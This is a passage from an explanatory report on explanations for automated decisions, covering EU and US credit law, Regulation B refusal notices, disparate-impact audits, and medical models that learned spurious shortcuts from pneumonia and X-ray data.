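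In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies where another company "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency could say that it only calculated the score, and the lender could say that it only received it.

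Two newer laws add to these rights. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone harmed by such a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

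The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the text of Article 86 unchanged, so the article has applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The Act will apply to a model that a bank puts into service before that date only if the bank later makes significant changes to the model's design. Read literally, this would exempt many existing models from Article 86 too.

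### Errors near a case

Freiesleben and colleagues examine what an explanation can prove about a refusal, judged by the lender's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it chooses a threshold τ and should approve an applicant with figures x if

p(x) > τ,

where p(x) is the true probability that someone with those figures repays. In practice, the bank has only a model's estimate of p and its own record of x. If these lead it to refuse an applicant whom the true values would have put above the threshold, the refusal is "epistemically" wrong. If she would in fact have repaid, it is "normatively" wrong.

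Explanations describe the model's estimate, not the true probability. Even from the bank's entire formula, the woman at (0, 1, 0) couldn't tell whether people with her figures usually repay.

Applicants can try to fill this gap with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely, so this looks like strong evidence that the refusal was wrong.

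If larger loans are never safer, the two decisions can't both be right. But the bank could reply that the refusal was correct and that lending 1,382 would have been the mistake. The example is also extreme, because it was the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants and the tree got only 68% of test cases right, when approving everybody would have got 70% right.

Freiesleben and colleagues construct a simpler case with one input, x, between 0 and 1, which could stand for the strength of an applicant's finances. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. They discuss an applicant at 0.20, and the table adds a second at 0.80.

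| Person | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant, x = 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Similar person, x = 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| Second applicant, x = 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Approve |
| Similar person, x = 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |

Both rejected applicants learn that a change of 0.06 would have got them the loan. Each can rightly object that someone so similar should get the same answer, but this shows only that the model was wrong about one of the two people. In the first applicant's case, the mistake was approving the similar person, while the second applicant should have been approved himself. The second applicant could add that stronger finances shouldn't count against him, but this too proves only that either his rejection or the similar person's approval was wrong.

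LIME has the same problem. For any applicant with x well above 0.5, it reports a coefficient of −2, although the true probability rises with x. The model correctly approves an applicant with x = 0.6 and wrongly refuses one with x = 0.9, but LIME gives both the same explanation.

An applicant might also compare an anchor with a rule that loan officers accept, for example that anyone with large savings deserves a loan. If the bank refuses everyone covered by the anchor, and some of them have large savings, it is wrongly refusing those people. The applicant may not be one of them. If she is, and the rule is correct, the bank was wrong to refuse her, but she can show that from the rule and the refusal without the anchor.

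All this assumes that the applicant's intuition is correct, but it may be wrong. For example, a bank can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove their results only for counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, but they expect other explanation methods to fall short too.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, requiring only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not to overturn it. The applicant who should have asked for 1,382 would surely deserve a review. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere near any given case. If every such error triggered a review, the bank might have to review a large share of its refusals.

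### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that an input was wrong. If the applicant proves that the lender's record is false, and the model approves her with the correct figures, the lender can defend the refusal only by disputing its own model.

A second kind is relevant information that the model doesn't use. The woman at (0, 1, 0) might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years, which the formula doesn't take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a lender estimates probabilities perfectly, using more evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes. But the bank has no model that includes rent, so she would have to persuade an employee that her rent record outweighs her debt.

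The third kind comes from training many models on the same data, varying only choices such as the random seed. Suppose that 30 out of 100 equally good models approve an applicant and 70 refuse her. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so the bank's way of building models gets her case wrong at least 30% of the time. This is a good reason to look at her case again, but it doesn't show that refusing her was a mistake, because the 70 models may be right.

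Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The CJEU judgment supports them on access to inputs and on information about how different data would have changed the result, but it doesn't mention comparisons with other models or a right to query the system.

### Wrong inputs

Supporters of explanations can reply that reasons help people discover wrong inputs, but Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals do this well. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its figure for her ratio of debt to income is too high. The figure might be wrong because of a clerical error, outdated data or a mistake in the calculation. If the bank told Aisha that a ratio below a certain level would have brought approval, she could work out that her real ratio was already below it and notice the error. But a refusal usually has many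 counterfactuals, and nothing ensures that the bank gives her this one.

The bank's loan formula shows how much the explanation matters. Suppose the woman at (0, 1, 0) really has debt one standard deviation below average. If her record were correct, she would score 0 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and get the loan.

| What the bank tells her | Would she notice the error? |
|---|---|
| With income more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, you would have got the loan | No, since it doesn't mention debt |
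| With slightly better figures than (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), you would have got the loan | Yes, because her real debt is already below 1/3 |
| Your debt took two points off your score | Probably, if she knows that her debt is low |
| Our records put your debt one standard deviation above average | Yes |

All four statements are true, and a bank that wanted to avoid complaints could choose the first. The last one is a copy of the record, not an explanation. Huang and Grote recommend that lenders ask applicants to confirm their data and then run the application again if anything is wrong. The copy would need to include calculated figures such as Aisha's ratio, because a mistake in the bank's arithmetic wouldn't show up in the raw data.

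Finding an error doesn't always change the decision. If the woman's real debt is average, her corrected score is −1 and the bank still refuses her.

### Forbidden criteria

Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is that the bank used a factor it shouldn't have. Huang and Grote think "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be sufficient grounds for a challenge. It doesn't matter if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview.

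Suppose the law prohibited lenders from using neighbourhood ratings. An applicant at (0.7, 0, −1) scores −0.6 under the loan formula and is refused, but he would score 0.4 if his neighbourhood had an average rating. If the bank removes the rating from the formula, he also scores 0.4 and gets the loan, so the counterfactual shows that he should not have been refused.

An applicant at (0.4, 0, 0) can also use the earlier test with a rating of 1 to show that a better neighbourhood would have got him the loan. But his own neighbourhood rating is zero, so removing that input from the formula leaves his score at −0.2. His proof that the bank uses a forbidden input justifies a review, but the review wouldn't change his result.

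Sometimes a model's use of forbidden criteria shows up only when several characteristics are changed together. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

A counterfactual may also need support from other facts. Huang and Grote discuss the case of Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder. If a better score on a personality test would have got him an interview, that would help his claim of discrimination. He would still have to establish that his condition explained the low score and did not affect his ability to do the job.

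### Letting people test their own changes

Since nobody can tell in advance which counterfactual a person needs, Huang and Grote propose that people choose their own. Each person could submit a limited number of altered applications and see the results. This would make it harder for a company to show only harmless counterfactuals, as it might when its interests conflict with the person's. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal.

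The woman at (0, 1, 0) could use one query to enter her real debt and learn that the bank's error caused the refusal. If she used two more to try neighbourhood ratings of 1 and 2, the model would refuse her both times. She might then wrongly conclude that it ignores neighbourhoods. A few queries can therefore confirm a fault that affected her, but they can't show that the model is free of faults.

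The limit on queries protects the provider's model and other people's data. If the bank returned exact scores, four well-chosen applications would reveal all three weights and the constant in its formula. A decision without a score reveals much less, but a group of applicants could still pool their answers. Huang and Grote accept that a limit makes people less likely to find what they need, and they say the right number of queries depends on the stakes.

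People also have to know what to ask. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. To object on this ground, he has to understand how both his diet and his disease affect his iron levels.

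Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help people choose their queries. They don't say how much it would be reasonable to spend on this. Counterfactuals would also lose much of their original appeal, which was that companies could produce them cheaply and anyone could understand them.

### From complaints to an audit

Even if few complaints overturn a decision, many similar ones could justify an audit. Suppose the credit bureau's mix-up affects one in 200 of the bank's 20,000 refusals in a year, or 100 people. If five of them complain about debts that aren't theirs, a regulator has a specific fault to investigate. An auditor who checked refusals at random would have to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of including even one affected person, and she might not recognise the error. But the five people will complain only if the bank's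 letters give them a reason to check their debt. If the letters mention only income, the regulator may never see the pattern.

An auditor can use evidence that is too weak to help an applicant. If 500 refused applicants each showed that the model would have approved them for a larger loan, none of them would have proved that their own refusal was wrong. But as long as larger loans are never safer, the model must be wrong in each case about the refusal, the larger loan, or both. The auditor is assessing the model, so she doesn't need to know which.

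One complaint with a verified counterfactual proves that the formula uses the neighbourhood rating. But complaints can't be used to measure how much the rating disadvantages an ethnic group, because the people who complain are not a random sample of applicants. Those who know their rights and have time to use them are likely to complain more often.

Neither Freiesleben and colleagues nor Huang and Grote give an example of complaints that led to an audit. CK's case comes close. Her complaint led a court to appoint an expert, who asked for a year of scores to check the agency's account. The agency had made this easier by sending her a score that plainly contradicted the refusal.

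Complaints also reveal only wrongful denials. In the example with a single input, the model wrongly approves the person at 0.26, who has no reason to object and may never learn of the bank's mistake.

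## Lending

American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, so explanations have been tested longer in credit than in any other field. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended in 1976 to race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011.

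According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the refusal notices are meant to make lending decisions more transparent and protect applicants from discrimination. They do much more to improve transparency than to protect applicants.

### From a score to a list of reasons

Suppose the woman at (0, 1, 0) applied to an American bank that uses the loan formula. Once her application is complete, the bank has 30 days to tell her its decision. It must state its principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action* quotes, requires the reasons to be specific. The bank can't just cite its internal policies or tell her that her score was too low.

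To pick out reasons, the bank has to compare her with other applicants. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods. In both, the bank subtracts her points for each factor from an average and ranks the factors by how far she fell short. The average can come from all applicants or only from those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

In the loan formula, the points for a factor are its weight times the applicant's value. If the three inputs are independent and follow bell curves, applicants exactly at the pass mark average 0.44 points for income, 0.44 for debt and 0.11 for postcode. Across all applicants, each factor averages zero points. The table shows the results of both methods for the woman and for a second refused applicant, whose inputs are (−0.3, 0, −0.8) and whose score is −2.4.

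| Applicant | Compared with | Income shortfall | Debt shortfall | Postcode shortfall | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | Applicants at the pass mark | 0.44 | 2.44 | 0.11 | Debt |
| (0, 1, 0) | All applicants | 0 | 2 | 0 | Debt |
| (−0.3, 0, −0.8) | Applicants at the pass mark | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.91 | Income |
| (−0.3, 0, −0.8) | All applicants | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | Postcode |

Both methods give debt as the woman's main reason. The second applicant's main reason is his income or his neighbourhood, depending on the method, and the bank may use either method. Because the model has only three inputs, the bank would probably list both reasons. If the model had 300 inputs, the choice of method could determine which ones the bank tells him about, because the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

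For a linear formula, comparing an applicant with all applicants gives the same figures as SHAP with an average applicant as the baseline, apart from the sign. Regulation B therefore leaves the choice of baseline partly to the lender. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example, which is easy to check for a formula. A neural network doesn't have separate points for each factor, so the lender first needs an attribution method to divide up the score, and has no exact result to compare with.

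### What the notice must include and what it can leave out

Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and the lender can't omit a principal one. It has to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what this has to do with repaying a loan. In the terms used here, the explanation must be faithful, and the lender can't replace it with a more plausible one.

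US law doesn't require much detail, though. The CFPB says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The woman's letter could give "level of debt" as its only reason. She would not learn that, with average income and an average neighbourhood, her debt must be more than half a standard deviation below average for her to be approved. European law requires more detail. Under CJEU case law, lenders must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied.

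Even a bare mention of debt could lead her to the credit bureau's mistake. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the bank to tell her if it relied on information from outside the bank. She then has 60 days to obtain more details. If the bank used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about her. Listing these factors explains the bureau's score but doesn't satisfy the bank's duty to explain its own decision.

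She can also ask the bank to reconsider. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender that considers credit history must, on request, consider information suggesting that the history misrepresents the applicant. Proof that the debt belongs to someone else would qualify, and her record of paying rent on time might too.

Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgement. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the lender's reasons for refusing her must come from the score. If she passes that stage and a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the parts of her record that the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses her, the notice must include reasons from both stages. If a rule refuses her automatically, for example after a bankruptcy, the notice must list that rule as a separate reason.

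A bank might give the borderline cases to a language model instead of an officer. It would still have to report the factors the model used, and the experiments by Mayne and colleagues give little reason to assume that the model's own account is accurate enough. The bank could restrict the model to a fixed list of factors and test each stated reason by changing that factor, so that it relies on the test rather than the model's explanation.

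### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which explain to other enforcement agencies how it reads the law. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, the circular's message is that a credit union must give clear and accurate reasons even if it does not understand its own algorithm.

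Circular 2023-03 concerned the sample notices that accompany Regulation B. Four of the ten notices are for refusals and list common reasons that a lender can tick. The CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason if it wasn't the real one. It also wanted more detail when lenders relied on unfamiliar data. A lender that reduced someone's credit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

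Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB (2025) announced this in a notice that also covers many other documents it had issued since 2011.

The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which is in Regulation B. The official interpretation still requires those reasons to be accurate and to match the factors scored, with no exception for models that are hard to understand. But applicants can no longer rely on the CFPB's stated view that unusual data call for extra detail, and the remaining comment about "length of residence" supports giving less detail. A lender could now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is a specific enough reason.

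### Testing the tools that produce the reasons

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with researchers from Stanford University to study whether lenders can meet this standard with complex models, and first published results in 2022. Seven companies that sell explanation software took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers applied the companies' tools and open-source methods such as SHAP to credit models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

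Researchers tested the tools' faithfulness by changing the inputs that a tool had identified as important for an applicant and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. They compared this with the effect of changing other inputs. Some tools could reliably find inputs that mattered, even in complex models. But no tool did best on every test, and the results depended on how the user set up the tool.

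This is encouraging for lenders who choose their tools carefully, but it is weaker support for the reasons given in any particular refusal letter. In a model with hundreds of inputs, most of which hardly affect a given applicant, a tool can easily do better than chance without finding the four that affected her most. Even an accurate attribution can be of little use to her. The woman at (0, 1, 0) can't do much with "level of debt" if she doesn't know what level the bank would accept.

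Turning the figures into words can introduce further errors, such as the reversed signs in the credit audit that Pan and colleagues cite. A reversed sign could cause a refusal letter to list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. She might not notice, because the lender doesn't have to state the direction of each factor's effect. A lender can avoid the problem by using a program to choose the reasons and insert fixed wording for each.

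An examiner who reviews the bank later doesn't have to judge whether its letters sound convincing. Regulation B makes lenders keep records of applications, for 25 months in the case of consumer loans, so she can take a sample of refusals and do the following for each:

1. Run the stored application through the version of the model that the bank used at the time.
2. Apply the bank's documented method for ranking factors.
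3. Compare the top factors with the reasons in the letter.
4. Check whether an automatic rule or a member of staff also played a part.

With the loan formula, the first three steps take a few minutes. With a neural network, she also needs the attribution software, its settings and the reference data. In both cases, she can find letters that cite a factor the model never used or omit the largest one. If the bank uses another company to send a joint notice, she should also check what the bank told that company. A bank that supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent mistakes isn't liable for the other company's errors.

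One of Regulation B's rules on age discrimination is also easy to check if the model is simple enough. A statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age, but it must treat people aged 62 or over at least as favorably as younger ones. If a scorecard awards points for each age band, the examiner only has to check in the table that the oldest band gets at least as many points as any other. In a neural network, age may interact with other inputs, so the examiner has to vary age across many applications.

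### Accurate notices and unequal results

Reading a model's inputs can't settle most questions about discrimination. Suppose the bank's applicants belong to two groups of equal size with the same distribution of income and debt. On average, the bank rates group A's neighbourhoods half a standard deviation above the mean and group B's half a standard deviation below it. Each letter correctly lists the factors that lowered the applicant's score.

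The table shows the share of each group the bank would approve, again assuming independent inputs that follow bell curves within each group. The second and third rows show the shares if the bank gave the neighbourhood rating less weight or removed it.

| Weight of postcode | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3% | 30.6% | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 33.1% | 6.6 |
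| 0 | 36.2% | 36.2% | 0 |

The gap of 12.7 points wouldn't be visible in a single refusal letter, or even in all of them together, because they leave out the people who got loans and don't record anyone's group. Many members of group B would receive letters that list only their income or debt, because those inputs have twice the weight of the postcode.

Lawyers call such a gap disparate impact when it results from a rule that is neutral on its face. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. An audit for disparate impact has three stages. The auditor first measures whether a practice harms one group more than another. The lender can then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. Finally, the auditor looks for a less discriminatory alternative, a different model that would meet the same need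 with a smaller gap.

Attributions can help with the last stage. On average, income and debt contribute the same amount for both groups, while postcode contributes one point more for group A, so the auditor sees at once where the gap comes from. But she can't tell from the attributions whether the second or third row of the table is a real alternative. She has to use records of past loans to check whether the model predicts repayment just as well with less weight on postcode, or with other inputs in its place.

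FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers tested this use too. The tools could identify inputs that contributed to differences between groups, but dropping those inputs one at a time was a poor way to find a better model. Automated searches that compared many models for both accuracy and fairness did better. In the loan formula, the gap comes entirely from the postcode, so removing the postcode closes it, but in a model with hundreds of related inputs, the remaining inputs can take over much of the effect of the one removed.

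New York's investigation of the Apple Card was an audit of this kind. In November 2019, a software developer complained on Twitter that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and others made similar complaints. The state's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its March 2021 report found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

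The investigators also looked into individual complaints, and the bank could explain its decisions. Better explanations at the start might have prevented some of the anger, but they would not have shown whether the bank treated women worse than comparable men. The department needed the applicants' data to determine that. The result covered one product in one state over a limited period, so it may not hold for later versions of the model.

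Upstart uses machine learning to assess borrowers for banks. Under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups, the law firm Relman Colfax monitored the company's lending from 2020 to 2024. It found that Black applicants were less likely to be approved, and it searched for alternative models with a smaller gap. The work ended in a disagreement about whether Upstart should adopt an alternative that might predict defaults slightly less well.

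The parties disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce the gap in approval rates, and how certain the lender must be that the loss of accuracy is real. They knew what the models did and how much the approval rates differed, so no explanation of either model could have resolved the dispute.

### The end of the federal effects test for most loans

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through disparate impact alone. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, abolished the test. Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't provide for it. Neutral criteria such as a neighbourhood rating are unlawful only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or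 disadvantaging individuals".

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. The agency was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The legal dispute is about the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, giving great weight to that act's language about the effects of a practice. The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA and points out that the effects test rested entirely on committee reports from the 1970s, which Congress never enacted.

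Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same words, "on the basis of", when it first recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. They add that ECOA requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. One federal appeals court has held that ECOA covers disparate impact, two others have assumed so without deciding, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

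The CFPB fears that the threat of liability deters lenders from trying new methods and leads them to take race into account when they design their policies, which ECOA was meant to prevent. Its critics say it gave no examples of lenders taking race into account for this reason. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many argued that the effects test matters especially for AI credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The agency answered policy objections by saying that "policy cannot override the law".

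The critics are right that intent is difficult to prove, whatever the correct reading of ECOA. If an algorithm learned the weights in the loan formula from past repayments, nobody decided that the neighbourhood rating should count for one point per standard deviation. An attribution can prove that the rating lowered an applicant's score, but not why the bank gave the rating to the algorithm. An auditor who has to prove intent needs emails, meeting minutes and records of the alternatives the bank rejected.

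Statistics can still contribute to such a case. One industry group told the CFPB that some of the evidence used to prove disparate impact could also help to show that a lender adopted a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason, or applied it inconsistently. The older test of resubmitting an application with only the race changed also remains useful, because lenders still may not consider race at all. A lender examining its own results through a formal "self-test" may use some information about applicants that it couldn't use to assess them.

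Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will most affect credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business lending. Mortgage lenders remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws that recognise it still apply. A national bank that offers both mortgages and credit cards therefore has good reason to keep testing its models, even if federal examiners no longer ask for some of the results.

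It is unclear how much applicants will lose. The agency expects lenders to save on compliance and some borrowers to benefit from lower prices. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, it also concedes that others may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. The agency says it lacks the data to quantify the savings. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the rule "an open invitation" for big banks and technology firms to discriminate by race.

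Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of these plaintiffs are companies, BLDS and SolasAI, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). BLDS provides statistical analysis to lenders and others. SolasAI, which took part in FinRegLab's study, sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models. Both companies have expertise in such audits and a commercial interest in lenders continuing to commission them.

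The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so it applies to lenders now. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the losing side to appeal, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Boston's federal district on 29 October 2026.

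### A state case about models and refusal reasons

States can enforce their own laws in the meantime. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models properly for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused applicants who weren't citizens or permanent residents.

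The attorney general also alleged that some refusal notices didn't give applicants the accurate, specific reasons that the law requires. Correcting the notices would not have fixed the other alleged problems. If Earnest had told every affected applicant that the default rate at their college had counted against them, each notice would have been accurate, but the disadvantage to Black and Hispanic applicants would have been just as large.

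Accurate notices might still have revealed the problem sooner, since "default rate at your college" is an odd enough reason to prompt complaints. The settlement required Earnest to improve how it governs and tests its models, which addresses the cause more directly than better notices could.

### How bank supervisors treat explanations

Supervisors who check that banks are financially sound also have reason to care how models work, because a bank that misjudges who will repay can lose a great deal of money even if it treats everyone fairly. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance on this "model risk", telling banks to have qualified people who hadn't built a model challenge it by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. An explanation can help reviewers examine the design, but they need repayment data to check the predictions.

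The supervisors issued new guidance on 17 April 2026 that excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers a conventional scoring model, even if it is a large neural network, but not a language model that summarises an applicant's file or drafts the reasons for refusing her. Under Regulation B, the bank must still make sure that those reasons are accurate, but it has less guidance on how to test the system that writes them.

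Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, expressly covers AI and machine learning. Under it, the Canadian supervisor expects banks to consider how explainable a model needs to be, given its risks. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its SS1/23 principles since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles define a model broadly and have no general exemption for generative AI.

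None of these supervisors accepts an explanation as a substitute for validation. A Canadian bank that can't fully explain a model may compensate with closer monitoring or tighter limits on its use. This is a sensible way to manage the risk of losses, because the bank eventually sees which borrowers default. It works less well for rejected applicants, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid.

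## Medicine

Hospitals usually find out what happened to their patients, so auditors can check many more predictions against outcomes for medical models than for lending models. But treatment changes outcomes, so if doctors treat a dangerous condition intensively, a model can learn that the condition is harmless, and patients' records will appear to confirm it.

### Lower risk for patients with asthma

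In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, and one rule rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers decided against using the neural networks because they might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see.

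Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with an interpretable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + terms for some pairs of inputs.

A doctor can look at each f plotted as a curve. If the term for asthma were −0.3, for example, the model would multiply the odds of dying by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, for a patient with asthma.

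The data covered about 14,000 patients, with 46 inputs each. The table compares four models by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Interpretable model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

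The interpretable model did best, which supports Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Its graphs showed the asthma effect again, and also that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients also got care sooner.

A test on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those with asthma received the same intensive care. An auditor could have found it with two queries that differed only in asthma, but only if she had thought to check asthma. The graphs let doctors review every input and spot effects that contradicted their medical knowledge. They could then redraw the asthma graph without retraining the model.

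Caruana's team was checking a model it had built itself and wanted to find the model's mistakes. The model's graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but it contained nothing about intensive care, so the doctors had to work out the cause.

### Letters at the edge of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported that neural networks could recognise the disease on chest X-rays with great accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested this claim in a 2021 paper. They trained networks in the usual way, taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. On new images from the same collections, the networks had an AUC above 0.99. On images from other hospitals, the AUC fell to the 0.70s.

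That drop proved that something was wrong but didn't show what. The researchers investigated in three steps:

1. They computed heat maps of the pixels that most affected each network's output.
2. They trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays so that a negative image would look positive to the classifier, or the reverse, and examined what it had changed.
3. They edited the suspicious features by hand and measured how the classifier's output changed.

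The heat maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the image edges and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. The generated images also changed these letters. When the researchers swapped the letters between two X-rays, the classifier's outputs changed as predicted. The position of the patient's shoulders also mattered. These features differed between the collections, so the networks could use them to identify an image's source and predict the diagnosis from it.

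The test at other hospitals found the fault without any explanations, and it would have been enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. The explanations helped to find the cause. A developer needs to know the cause to repair the model, and an auditor needs to know it to judge whether other systems trained on similar data have the same problem. Explanations could also reveal a shortcut that happens to work at every hospital in the test. For example, if all of them X-rayed their sickest patients lying down, a classifier that recognised the posture would pass the test at each one.

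### Skin images and physicians' judgement

In 2023, DeGrave, Lee and colleagues extended the method to five systems that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. For each system, they trained a generator to produce pairs of images that appeared to show the same spot, one that the classifier rated more likely to be melanoma and one it rated less likely. Dermatologists then described how the images in each pair differed. The researchers counted how often each difference came up, which turned many explanations of single images into a description of each classifier's general behaviour.

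The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the spot, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A clinic with a different camera or lighting could therefore get different diagnoses for the same patient.

An ordinary heat map would probably have shown much less, because colour balance affects every pixel and so no patch stands out. The blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment didn't stand out either. A pair of generated images makes the change visible, and someone who knows what skin looks like can identify it.

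This method takes more work than reading a provider's explanations, because the auditors had to train a generator for every classifier and recruit specialists to examine the results. A generator may also change several things at once, so the difference a dermatologist notices isn't necessarily the one that changed the classifier's output. To test whether colour balance had an effect, an auditor would change only that in a real photograph and submit both versions.

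### Bias that came from predicting the wrong thing

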